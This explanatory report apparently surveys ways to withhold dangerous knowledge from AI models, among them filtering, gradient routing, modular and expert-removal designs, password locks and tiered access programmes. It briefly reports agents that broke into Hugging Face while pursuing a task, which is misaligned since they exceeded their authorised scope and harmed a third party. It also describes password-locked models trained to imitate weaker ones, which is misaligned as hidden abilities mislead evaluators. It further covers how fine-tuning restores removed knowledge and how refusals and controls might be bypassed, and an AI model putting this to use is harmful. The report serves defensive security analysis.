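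DETER did better than document filtering on this measure but needed more than ten times as much fine-tuning. The researchers continued the attack on their two largest models until the fine-tuning text amounted to 0.08% of the pretraining text. At that point, the DETER models were still worse at medical questions than the document-filtered models, but no worse than the token-filtered ones. The counts of 0.10 million and 2.09 million tokens therefore probably understate how much fine-tuning it takes to restore useful medical knowledge. They may also exaggerate how much DETER adds to a good token filter.

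This is one reason not to compare the 2.09 million tokens with the 305 million in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. The two numbers measure different things, and dividing one by the other would suggest that models with plain document filtering were about 146 times as resistant as those with filtering and suppression, which makes little sense.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Glarou and Jaggi |
|---|---|---|
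| Knowledge left out | Biology related to weapons | Medicine |
| Largest model | 6.9 billion weights | 1.03 billion weights |
| Pretraining text | 550 billion tokens | About 20.6 billion tokens |
| Fine-tuning | 305 million tokens (0.055%) | 2.09 million tokens (0.010%) |
| Test | Questions about biology | Predicting medical papers |
| What the number marks | The end of the attack | The point of recovery |

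If O'Brien and colleagues had measured when their filtered models could predict biology papers as well as the unfiltered one, they might have found a much smaller number. The subject also matters. Medicine is broad, and a model can pick up much of its vocabulary from ordinary biology and health news, while the details of how a particular virus spreads appear in far fewer places. To compare the methods properly, researchers would have to use them on the same model and subject, then attack each version until it reached the same score on the same questions.

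### When the missing data is easy to find

Developers have also used filtering for models of biological sequences. Evo 2, released in 2025, was trained on DNA. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants, to avoid helping anyone design a human virus. Researchers later fine-tuned a version of Evo 2 on genomes of viruses that infect people and restored part of the missing ability.

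The case illustrates how much the protection depends on access to the missing data, since filtering data out of a model's training set doesn't make it scarcer. Scientists publish viral genomes in public databases, already sorted by species, so an attacker doesn't need to pay experts to assemble a training set. O'Brien and colleagues hope that data will be the bottleneck, which is more plausible for laboratory know-how that nobody has written down in one place.

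### Missing facts and general reasoning

Filtering should work best when a capability depends on precise facts that appear in only a few documents and that no model could work out by reasoning alone, such as which mutations researchers observed in a particular experiment.

Filtering works less well on tendencies, such as using abusive language or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other projects that filtered toxic and other harmful text, and both produced models that were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned some of these models themselves, the filtered versions were not consistently harder to corrupt than unfiltered ones. They hypothesise that this is because such behaviour requires no precise knowledge; a model can insult somebody using words it learned from polite text.

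General reasoning is also hard to filter out, because a model learns it from almost all its training data. Planning an experiment, finding the mistake in a calculation and understanding a scientific paper all help with dangerous work, but customers also pay for these skills. A narrow skill can be easier to filter out if its training material is easy to recognise. In Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, small models that had trained without multiplication and division were slow to learn them later. A similar boundary would be much harder to find in computer security. A developer could remove descriptions of known attacks, but a model that understands software well enough to repair a flaw may also be able to find and exploit one.

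Most dangerous projects would need both facts and reasoning, so filtering out the facts could still hold an attacker back. But the same general reasoning helps the model use any facts it gets. Rathi and Radford say that filtering may stop improving as models get larger, and may instead become less effective, because very capable models might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that slip through or from material they find with a search tool. The largest model in any of these text experiments had 6.9 billion weights, so they don't settle the question.

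For the hypothetical company, virology is therefore a much better candidate for filtering than toxicology, which both of its products need.

The company would also have to decide whether a second pretraining run was worth the money. A $476,000 computing contract covered all the pretraining in O'Brien and colleagues' project, but their models were deliberately modest, and a leading general model would cost far more. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could avoid paying for a second run by training a filtered model for the public and then teaching a copy the missing material for trusted users, because most of the benefit of filtering comes early in pretraining.

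## Experiments on one model delivered in a full and a reduced version

The company could also make both versions, one for most customers and one for approved antiviral laboratories, from a single model. The model learns from all the text, but training steers what it learns about virology into a marked part of the network, and the company cuts that part out of the version for most customers. In small models, the reduced version resists fine-tuning about as well as a filtered model does. A newer method works on large models that already know the subject, but it removes less of the knowledge.

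### Steering knowledge into a marked part

In ordinary training, every passage of text can change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed controlling which weights learn from which text. In simplified form, each weight's update gets an extra factor:

*θ_i* ← *θ_i* − *η* · *m_i*(*x*) · ∂*L*(*x*)/∂*θ_i*.

Here *x* is the passage, *L* is the prediction error and *η* is the step size. The factor *m_i*(*x*) is 1 if the passage may change weight *i* and 0 otherwise. For a virology passage, it is 1 for weights in the marked part and 0 for the rest. The model still processes the passage with the whole network, but stores what it learns in the marked part, which the developer can later delete.

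The researchers first tried gradient routing on a model with 28 million weights trained on children's stories. They added extra neurons, steered what the model learned from stories about trees and forests into them, deleted them after training, and briefly retrained the model on other stories to repair the damage. They then tried to restore the lost ability with 64 tree stories. When every tree story was labelled, the ability was hardest to restore after filtering, and gradient routing did no better than RMU once the researchers allowed for its general damage to the model. When some labels were missing, gradient routing beat filtering, although the model was worse at the other stories.

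When a filter misses a document, the model learns from it as it would from any other. Cloud and colleagues suggest that gradient routing handles such documents better because of an effect they call absorption. Once the marked part of the model has learned something about trees, that part also helps predict unlabelled tree stories. This leaves less error for the other weights to correct, so they learn less about trees. In another model, the researchers steered only the word "California" to a single internal value, which also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

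They also tried to isolate virology in a model with 700 million weights by steering just 20 words and word fragments, including "virus" and "genome". Deleting the marked part at first worsened the model's prediction of ordinary web text even more than its prediction of biology papers. After a short repair and retraining on two biology papers, the error was 0.18 higher than normal on biology and 0.03 higher on web text. The method had separated the two subjects, but retraining on only two papers is a very weak attack.

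### Stricter masking and missing labels

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version of gradient routing called selective gradient masking. Gradient routing masked signals as they passed back through the network, which disturbed the rest of the training and still let some unmarked weights learn from the unwanted text. Selective gradient masking calculates all the updates normally and then discards the unwanted ones.

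| Text | Parts the model uses | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | All | The marked part |
| Labelled as ordinary | All except the marked part | All except the marked part |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The second row prepares the model for life without the marked part, and the third relies on absorption. To measure how well absorption works, the researchers trained models on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one test they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the marked part, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. The leakage into the other weights was therefore

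965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%.

The figure would be 100% for a filter that missed the same text. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, though all of these models are tiny.

The main recovery test used a model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. The researchers fine-tuned each reduced model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as a model trained normally.

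| Method | Biology tokens needed for recovery |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Wikipedia's biology articles made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million, so an attacker would need about two-thirds as much biology text as the model saw in training. The masked model was slightly worse at general subjects, which could have made it look more resistant than it was. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models of similar general ability, it resisted the attack for about as long as the one with only the biology articles removed.

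With the strictest masking, however, the full version knew only as much biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the normal computing. A looser setting improved the full version but left more biology in the reduced one. The next table gives each model's knowledge of biology as the share of normal training computing that would have produced it.

| Method | Full version | Reduced version |
|---|---|---|
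| Strict masking | 15% | 1% |
| Looser masking | 70% | 12% |
| Filtering out biology articles | None | 5% |

An antiviral laboratory would have little use for a full version that was poor at virology, so the company would probably have to loosen the masking and accept a reduced version with more virology knowledge than a filtered model.

### A separate module for each subject

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Each layer of their model has a core that is always on and a small module for each restricted subject. The layer's output is

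*E*_core(*h*) + Σ_*i* *m_i* *E_i*(*h*),

where *h* is the information entering the layer, *E_i* is the module for subject *i*, and *m_i* is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. With modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 possible versions. Filtering would need a separate run for each.

Virology text always trains the virology module and sometimes the core too, which creates the same trade-off as in Shilov and colleagues' work. In a test on children's stories, the model was better at restricted topics with their modules on when text about those topics always trained the core than when it never did. However, its ability on those topics was also much easier to restore with the modules off.

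In models of up to five billion weights, the reduced versions resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtered models. But the attack used only about half a million tokens per subject, and Roland and colleagues say that a better-equipped attacker should expect to recover some of the removed knowledge. They ran the two largest sizes only once. The reduced versions again had an advantage over filtered models when half the training data was unlabelled. They did only as well on the removed subjects as a normal model after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtered models. Much of the skill of predicting a virology paper is general knowledge of English, which helps explain why even the lower figure is as high as 60%.

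A simpler method did nearly as well when all the labels were present. The researchers trained a model without the restricted subjects, froze it, and then trained a separate low-rank adapter on each subject. With the removable chemistry adapter described earlier, the general model underneath still contained virology knowledge. Here that knowledge is in an adapter, so a customer without that adapter has only a filtered model. Unlike the modules, however, the adapters interfered with each other when several were active.

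### Removable experts

All these methods have to start before the model learns the unwanted subject, so it is too late to use them on the company's general model, which has already learned it. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe REX, a method that starts from a finished model. It works on mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and picks a few (8 out of 256 in two of the paper's three models). The layer then adds up the chosen experts' outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

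In the first stage, REX finds the experts that hazardous text uses more than ordinary text does. If *f* is the share of tokens for which the router picks expert *i*, the score is

Δ_*i* = *f_i*(hazardous) − *f_i*(ordinary).

An expert that the router picks for 40% of both kinds of text scores zero, because it is probably doing general work. One that it picks for 10% of hazardous tokens and 2% of ordinary ones scores 8 percentage points. REX copies the eight highest-scoring experts in each layer and weakens the originals. During further training, hazardous text updates only the copies, and ordinary text updates only the original experts. REX switches off the copies for ordinary text, so the original experts must process it without them. Extra penalties train the router to send hazardous tokens to the copies and ordinary tokens elsewhere.

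The paper describes this stage as "relocating" the knowledge, which is a slight overstatement. In four of the six experiments, the copies already had the knowledge and their weights stayed fixed during this stage. The training mainly weakened the knowledge in the originals and redirected the router.

In the second stage, the developer cuts out the copies and applies RMU to suppress what remains. In the third, it puts the copies back, fine-tunes the whole model to follow instructions, and cuts them out again to make the public version. Approved users get the model with the copies still in it.

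The table shows scores on the WMDP biology questions, where random guessing would score 25%. Fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of instructions and answers, from which the researchers had removed life-science material.

| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Reduced, before RMU | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Reduced, after RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
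| Full, after RMU | 80.8% | 61.9% | 71.0% |
| Full, after fine-tuning | 81.7% | 78.6% | 76.4% |
| Reduced, cut after fine-tuning | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| Reduced, cut before fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Original with RMU only, after fine-tuning | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

Cutting out the copies removed something specific, because Intern-S2's score hardly changed when the researchers cut the same number of randomly chosen original experts instead. But much of the knowledge remained in the model, and the low scores before fine-tuning depended on RMU, which fine-tuning can undo.

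Jin and colleagues attribute the lower scores after fine-tuning to the router. While the copies are in place, it keeps sending them tokens related to the hazardous subject, so most of what the model learns from those tokens is stored in the copies and removed with them. This worked only partly, since the score of Intern-S2's reduced version still rose from 29.6% to 55.0%. The fine-tuning data contained no life sciences, so some of the increase probably came from knowledge that RMU had suppressed.

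The paper's main result, a rise from 32.4% to only 42.8% for Qwen3.5, also depends on who does the fine-tuning. The developer has the copies and can cut them out afterwards, but a customer who downloads the reduced version has no copies to absorb the updates. In the test closest to that customer's position, the researchers cut the copies out before fine-tuning, and Qwen3.5 reached 63.0%. That is a rise from about 13% to 65% of the original model's advantage over guessing, without any training on biology. An attacker would use biology papers, which Jin and colleagues did not try.

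The cybersecurity results were better, though there was less knowledge to recover in the first place. When the researchers cut the copies out before fine-tuning, all three models ended at about 36%, compared with original scores of 51% to 59%.

The reduced biology models also lost some harmless knowledge. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5's score on ten biology and health subjects fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, while its score on other academic subjects fell by less than three points. A chemistry assistant needs some of that biology to suggest useful medicines.

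### Locking the ability with a password

A developer could instead give everyone the same weights and make the ability depend on a password. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to use certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a weaker model. They wanted to test whether evaluators could uncover hidden abilities, and found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore one without the password.

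The password lock suppresses the virology knowledge without removing it, so every copy the company gave out would still contain that knowledge. The lock could be useful on the company's own servers, where customers cannot retrain the model, but an ordinary access check would do the same job and be easier to change if somebody shared the password.

### If one of the versions leaks

What a thief gets from stealing the reduced version depends on how the company made it. A thief who steals the full version gets everything, including the virology, however cleanly the company separated it from the rest of the model.

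| Design | If the reduced version leaks | If the full version leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Separation during pretraining | In small models, about as hard to restore as after filtering | Nothing to restore |
| Removable experts | Ordinary fine-tuning restores much of the biology | Nothing to restore |
| Password lock | The ability is in the weights, behind the lock | The same weights, perhaps with the password |

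Someone who already has the reduced version needs to obtain only the missing part, which is smaller than the full model. In Roland and colleagues' largest model, each module had about 351 million weights, which would fit in a file of roughly 0.7 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, compared with about 10 gigabytes for the whole model. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, putting the copied experts back raised Qwen3.5's biology score from 32.4% to 80.8%, even though RMU had changed the rest of the model in the meantime. If the company published the reduced version, it would have to guard the missing part as carefully as the full model.

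Roland and colleagues suggest serving every customer from one model and switching modules on for those with permission. This saves money, but it puts the virology module on machines that also serve the public. The company could keep the module on separate machines for approved laboratories, but it would then have to run two services. If customers can download the model with different modules, two of them could combine their files into a version that the company had approved for neither, because the modules fit the same core and work together.

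The company should also host the full version itself. If an approved laboratory kept a copy on its own servers, a thief could steal it from there, no matter how hard it was to restore the reduced version to full capability.

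## What the restricted models on offer in 2026 show

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all gave selected customers access to abilities they withheld from the public. These offers resemble the hypothetical toxicology model much more than the chemistry assistant. The developers made dangerous knowledge easier to use and restricted who could use it, rather than trying to remove it from the models. The protection therefore depends mainly on access controls and hardly at all on recovery cost.

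### The models and who can use them

OpenAI released four cybersecurity models in 2026, in April, June, August and November, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026). The first was GPT-5.4-Cyber, and the fourth, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on 5 November. OpenAI made the third, GPT-5.6-Cyber, by training a general-purpose model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to be better at tasks such as finding unknown software flaws and combining several of them into a working attack, according to its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). The training also made the model refuse less often when a request could help either an attacker or a defender. GPT-6 Cyber is a similar version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship general model. OpenAI also trained it to stay within the scope that researchers set, according to the company's *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

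Customers apply for these models through Daybreak, a programme with two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models without some of the usual filters, for work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Daybreak Red gives them the cyber models, for attacks that system owners have authorised to find weak points. At launch, only some Red customers could use GPT-6 Cyber, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within weeks.

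GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's family of models for the life sciences, is closer to the invented company's business because its uses include medicinal chemistry. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes the model as better than its general counterparts at reasoning about molecules, proteins and genes and at using scientific databases. It scored higher than the general model GPT-5.4 on 6 of the 11 research tasks in LABBench2. OpenAI offered it to companies in the United States in April and to eligible organisations worldwide in September.

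GPT-Rosalind also has two tiers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Discovery is for everyday work such as analysing data and planning experiments. Research is for more advanced biology, comes with less strict monitoring and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. An organisation with Discovery access must pass another review to use Research. OpenAI kept the biology in its product and vetted the firms that use it, whereas the invented company planned to remove virology from its product for drug firms.

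In April, Anthropic gave 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a scheme for securing important software, and in June it added about 150 organisations, according to *Anthropic Boosts Project Glasswing To 150 Organizations In 15 Countries* (2026). In October it merged Glasswing into a larger Cyber Verification Program with three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1 with restrictions switched on, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is available only through the tiers. The two may be the same model with different safeguards, but the press reports on the October changes don't establish this.

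Riley (2026) notes in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that Google gave vetted defenders the first access to Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model, in September. Shao reports that Google offers them the model without cyber guardrails through its Fairwind Program. If so, Google did not need a specialised version, because approved users get the general model with fewer restrictions.

| Product | What approved users get | Who can apply or take part |
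|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | The general model with fewer filters | Individuals and organisations doing defensive work |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber | Extra cyber training and fewer refusals | Daybreak Red customers, at first only some of them for GPT-6 Cyber |
| GPT-Rosalind | Extra biology and chemistry skills | Organisations and US university laboratories that pass a review |
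| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's most capable cyber model, with fewer blocks at higher tiers | Members of the Cyber Verification Program |
| Gemini 4 Argon through Fairwind | The general model without cyber guardrails | Vetted defenders |

None of these products has lost its general abilities. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*, the technical documentation for GPT-5.6-Cyber, lists web search, image generation and operating a computer among the tools the model can use. OpenAI doesn't claim to have removed anything from the model. The fine-tuning experiments described earlier suggest that most of Sol's knowledge of other subjects is still in the cyber model's weights, so anyone who stole them would probably get most of the general model too.

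### Refusals inside and outside the model

OpenAI measured the effect of its cyber training with an internal test, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. The test measures how often a model responds, instead of refusing, when asked for help with tasks such as building chains of exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), bypassing logins and gaining higher privileges on a computer.

| Model | Access | Requests completed |
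|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ordinary, with filters | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue, without those filters | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The figures measure willingness more than skill. They also cover only advanced requests of the kind attackers might make, so Sol's 1.5% does not mean it refuses nearly every security question.

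Switching off the filters raised Sol's completion rate by only half a percentage point, so almost all refusals of these requests come from the model itself. OpenAI used more training to bring out Sol's suppressed tendency to help, and someone who stole Sol's weights could try to do the same. In an experiment described earlier, ten examples were enough to make an older and much smaller model stop refusing harmful requests, although nobody outside OpenAI knows how many Sol would need.

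Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5.5 gave a very different result. The company ran the model under several sets of safeguards (Help Net Security, *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, 2026). The model had five attempts at each of ten challenges that required it to plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation.

| Safeguards | Attempts blocked | Attempts that succeeded |
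|---|---|---|
| Ordinary access | 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

Opus 5.5 succeeded 67.6% of the time without safeguards, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). That is about the same as 34 out of 50. The model had the ability in every row of the table, but blocks outside the model kept most users from reaching it. If somebody stole the weights, those blocks would stay on Anthropic's servers, so the thief might not have to retrain the model.

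The two companies' results indicate that how hard it is to misuse a stolen general model depends on where its developer put the restriction. The restriction's location matters much less to a customer while the model stays on the developer's servers. The results don't establish that one model refuses more than the other, because the companies used different requests.

In the Defense Access result, every attempt that was not blocked succeeded, so an approved user with bad intentions might get what they wanted by trying again. But repeated blocks would give Anthropic a reason to look at the account.

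### What the specialised training adds

The evidence is mixed on whether the cyber models are far more capable than the general ones. If they are, keeping them from attackers would matter a great deal, even if the general models were easy to misuse.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, and at finding new flaws and judging how serious they were. But it did worse on a test that included writing reports about flaws, apparently because its reports were sometimes too short. Sol also did better on a harder exploit test that limited the models to 300 steps, though the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600.

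GPT-6 Cyber seems to be a larger improvement. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a test of exploiting a specified flaw, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. In a test of finding weaknesses in websites, it found 40.3% of them and Astra found 32%, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). The same report also gives results for RemoteExploitBench, where GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks and Astra, used through Daybreak Blue, completed none because it refused them all. This comparison therefore again measures willingness. GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, so the benchmark had only about 20.

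Irregular, an AI security company, tested both models and found a smaller difference. It judged them broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber was stronger on long tasks with many steps. Riley reports this conclusion from OpenAI's system card, the document that describes a model's safety tests. In separate challenges that OpenAI wrote, neither model got past fully hardened targets.

Progress in the general models may have mattered more than specialisation. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems (38%), up from 34 (15%) for Sol, another general-purpose model. OpenAI rates both Astra and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, the highest level of cyber danger on its scale.

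An attacker who can't get GPT-6 Cyber might therefore do nearly as well with Astra, if they could bypass its refusals. Restricting the cyber model protects the public only to the extent that those refusals are hard to bypass. In the earlier cost model, bypassing them would be another route to the same ability.

### Staying within the customer's instructions

Security testers want a model that attacks only the systems they name. OpenAI had a particular reason to work on this. In July, its test environments were running agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, and while pursuing a task these agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

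OpenAI then built a test called ExploitGym Honeypot. As Riley explains, the test gives the model a difficult assignment in an environment with supporting services that are easy to break into. Attacking any of those services counts as a violation. Without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber committed violations in 0.07% of graded runs and GPT-5.6-Cyber in 5.51%. With the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber committed none.

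The result with instructions is less informative than it looks. A rate of 0.07% requires more than 1,300 runs, because a single violation in fewer runs would be a higher percentage. Suppose OpenAI also ran the version with instructions 1,300 times and saw no violations. The highest true rate *p* that would still give such a clean result one time in twenty satisfies

(1 − *p*)^1300 = 0.05,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.23%. A test of that size could not show that the instructions made any difference to GPT-6 Cyber. The large improvement over the older model is much harder to explain by chance.

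GPT-6 Cyber's result on the honeypot test may still be partly due to familiarity. The test draws on the Hugging Face break-in. The model's training included a simulation of the same break-in, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays reporting by CyberScoop. A few days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a general warning to it that an absence of failures in tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

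Even a perfect score would address only the risk that a model exceeds its instructions. If a customer falsely claimed permission to attack a bank, a model that kept to that scope would attack it. Someone who stole the weights could choose any target. The access controls have to guard against dishonest customers and thieves.

### The access controls one by one

**Identity checks** are meant to keep out people who apply under false names. OpenAI verifies the identity of Daybreak users and has them make legal declarations about how they will use the models. Anthropic also requires an identity check for its lowest tier, and individual researchers may qualify if they have a record of reporting flaws. Such a record is useful evidence because it takes time and skill to build. But a check when someone applies can't predict whether an honest applicant will later sell access or turn to crime.

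**Organisational review** deals with applicants who have proved their identity but have no good reason to use the model. For GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI considers whether an organisation does legitimate research with a clear public benefit, has its own controls against misuse, and can limit access to approved staff. Somebody with authority to represent the organisation has to apply, and a verified owner or administrator has to give final approval, which makes it harder for an employee to get access without the employer knowing. Anthropic admits only organisations to its Red Team tier and reviews applicants for the highest tier together with the US government.

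After OpenAI's review, much of the work of restricting access falls to the customer. OpenAI warns administrators that switching off GPT-Rosalind for one role may not remove a person's access, because another role can still grant it. A mistake in the customer's settings can therefore give the model to someone the customer meant to exclude, even after a careful review by OpenAI.

A **hardware security key** is a small physical device that a user needs to log in, so a criminal who tricks the user into revealing a password still can't get in. OpenAI has required these keys for all individual Daybreak accounts since 1 September. FIDO Alliance's *openai will gate its most capable cyber models* argues that this makes accounts much harder to take over and resell.

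Hardware keys are harder to require for software, because a program can't touch a key every time it sends a request. According to Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*, if OpenAI requires the key for API use, a person has to complete the login by hand at least once, which is awkward for automated systems. If OpenAI lets some requests through without the key, an attacker could steal the credentials of a session that is already open.

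By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from networks on an approved list, so a thief could not simply use stolen credentials from any other network. An intruder who had already broken into the customer's network could still use them there.

**Monitoring** is the main defence against approved users who misuse a model, and it can also catch a model that exceeds its instructions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) describes OpenAI's safeguards, which include monitoring for actions outside the user's authorisation and checks that block especially dangerous help. OpenAI also encourages customers to use a setting that reviews an agent's riskier actions before the agent carries them out. Anthropic blocks some actions, such as deploying ransomware, even for Red Team customers.

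Misuse is hard to detect because an authorised attack and a criminal one can look the same. Monitoring also conflicts with customers' wish for privacy. Anthropic generally requires members of its programme to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse. But it made a temporary exception for organisations that already had approval to use Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 without data retention, Help Net Security reports. Anthropic plans a system that would keep the data in the customer's cloud storage, with the safeguards still in place.

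**Tiers** limit how much damage one bad or stolen account can do. Based on OpenAI's test, someone who took over a Daybreak Blue account with access to Sol would have 2.0% of their advanced requests completed, compared with 95.0% for a Red account with GPT-5.6-Cyber. Tiers also let the developer focus its vetting on the smaller group with the most access.

**Limits on fine-tuning** stop customers from training away whatever restrictions remain. OpenAI's documentation for Daybreak Red lists fine-tuning as unsupported for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Customers don't get the weights either, so they can't carry out the retraining attacks from the laboratory experiments. The limits also prevent honest customers from adapting the model to their own work. OpenAI offers a partial substitute with GPT-Rosalind. Customers can have the model analyse files on their own systems, which leaves its weights unchanged.

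These controls do less to stop customers from copying a model by training another on its outputs. The published limits for Daybreak Red start at 500 requests and 500,000 tokens a minute. If each exchange took 1,000 tokens, a customer could collect 1,000 exchanges in two minutes, and some researchers have fine-tuned capable models on about that many examples. Limits at this level mostly manage demand on the servers. To prevent copying, OpenAI would have to rely on vetting, contracts and monitoring. Its terms for GPT-Rosalind, for instance, allow only internal use and forbid customers from passing on access through their own products.

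### Whether defenders get weaker tools

Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA. OpenAI's figures partly support this complaint, since Blue raised Sol's completion rate only from 1.5% to 2.0%. Even in the Red tier, GPT-5.5-Cyber failed to complete more than two-fifths of the requests, and OpenAI says it trained the next model partly in response to researchers who kept getting refusals.

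However, the test consists of requests for advanced attack techniques, so the completion rate doesn't measure how often Blue refuses the defensive work OpenAI recommends it for, such as code review and incident response. The size of defenders' disadvantage also depends on how good the attackers' open-weight models are.

The developers' main reply is that early access gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. A fix also protects people who never had access to the model. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious new flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla has released fixes for many of them. The researchers also developed exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core software on many servers.

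Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find. Glasswing partners and Anthropic together found at least 134,500 flaws between April and October, and Punto Informatico reports just over 9,300 patches so far, or about one for every fourteen flaws. The backlog may be less serious than this ratio suggests, because many of the flaws may be minor and one patch can fix several. But a head start is much less useful if defenders find flaws faster than they fix them.

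The other response is to give more people access. OpenAI is extending both its tiers and has announced a $1 billion programme to help government agencies and essential services pay for access, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. Anthropic expects that many companies doing defensive work will qualify for Defense Access.

Each new customer adds a little risk. Suppose every approved organisation has the same small chance *q*, over a year, of misusing its access or losing control of it, and that these events are independent. The chance of at least one failure among *n* organisations is

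1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If *q* were 0.1%, a figure invented for illustration, the chance would be about 5% with 50 organisations, 18% with 200 and over 99% with 5,000. Better vetting lowers *q*, but anyone running a programme with thousands of members has to expect failures and be able to notice them quickly. The argument for wide access is therefore strongest for the lower tiers, where a single failure does less harm.

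### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders can test some of the developers' claims about capability. Mozilla rated the Firefox flaws itself, and Irregular tested both of OpenAI's latest models, although in cooperation with OpenAI. The completion rates and the honeypot results come from OpenAI's own tests, which nobody else can repeat or judge for how closely they match real use without the full set of requests and runs.

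The access controls are even harder to judge. An outsider would want to know how many applicants the companies reject, how many approved accounts they later suspend, and how much of a testing team's deliberate misuse their monitoring catches. OpenAI says that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, but that figure doesn't show how well it chose them. The number of suspensions would be ambiguous on its own, because a low number could mean that customers behave well or that OpenAI rarely notices misuse.

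## Reported leaks and unauthorised access

Developers publish little about how well their access controls work, so most of what outsiders know comes from publicised failures. Meta lost control of model weights in 2023, as did Mistral in 2024, and unauthorised people used an Anthropic model in 2026. In at least two of these cases, the access came from someone authorised to have it.

### LLaMA and its approved researchers

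In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of general-purpose language models with up to 65 billion weights. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply to download the weights for noncommercial use, and Meta decided case by case. CyberScoop noted that approved researchers could fine-tune the model for any purpose.

Somebody posted a BitTorrent link to Meta's LLaMA model on the web forum 4chan on 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests for access, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Meta responded with copyright complaints. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that one user's copy went offline but the original link kept working. Meta did not deny the leak, and said its approach still balanced responsibility and openness.

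Some 4chan members soon claimed to be running LLaMA on their own computers. In June, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta that people had used the model to generate profiles and automate conversations on Tinder. They also mentioned Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers had made by fine-tuning LLaMA to follow instructions. Stanford took Alpaca offline shortly after release because it gave false and troubling answers. The researchers withheld Alpaca's weights while they discussed the matter with Meta, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Alpaca shows how quickly others can adapt a released model, but it is weak evidence of what people did with leaked copies.

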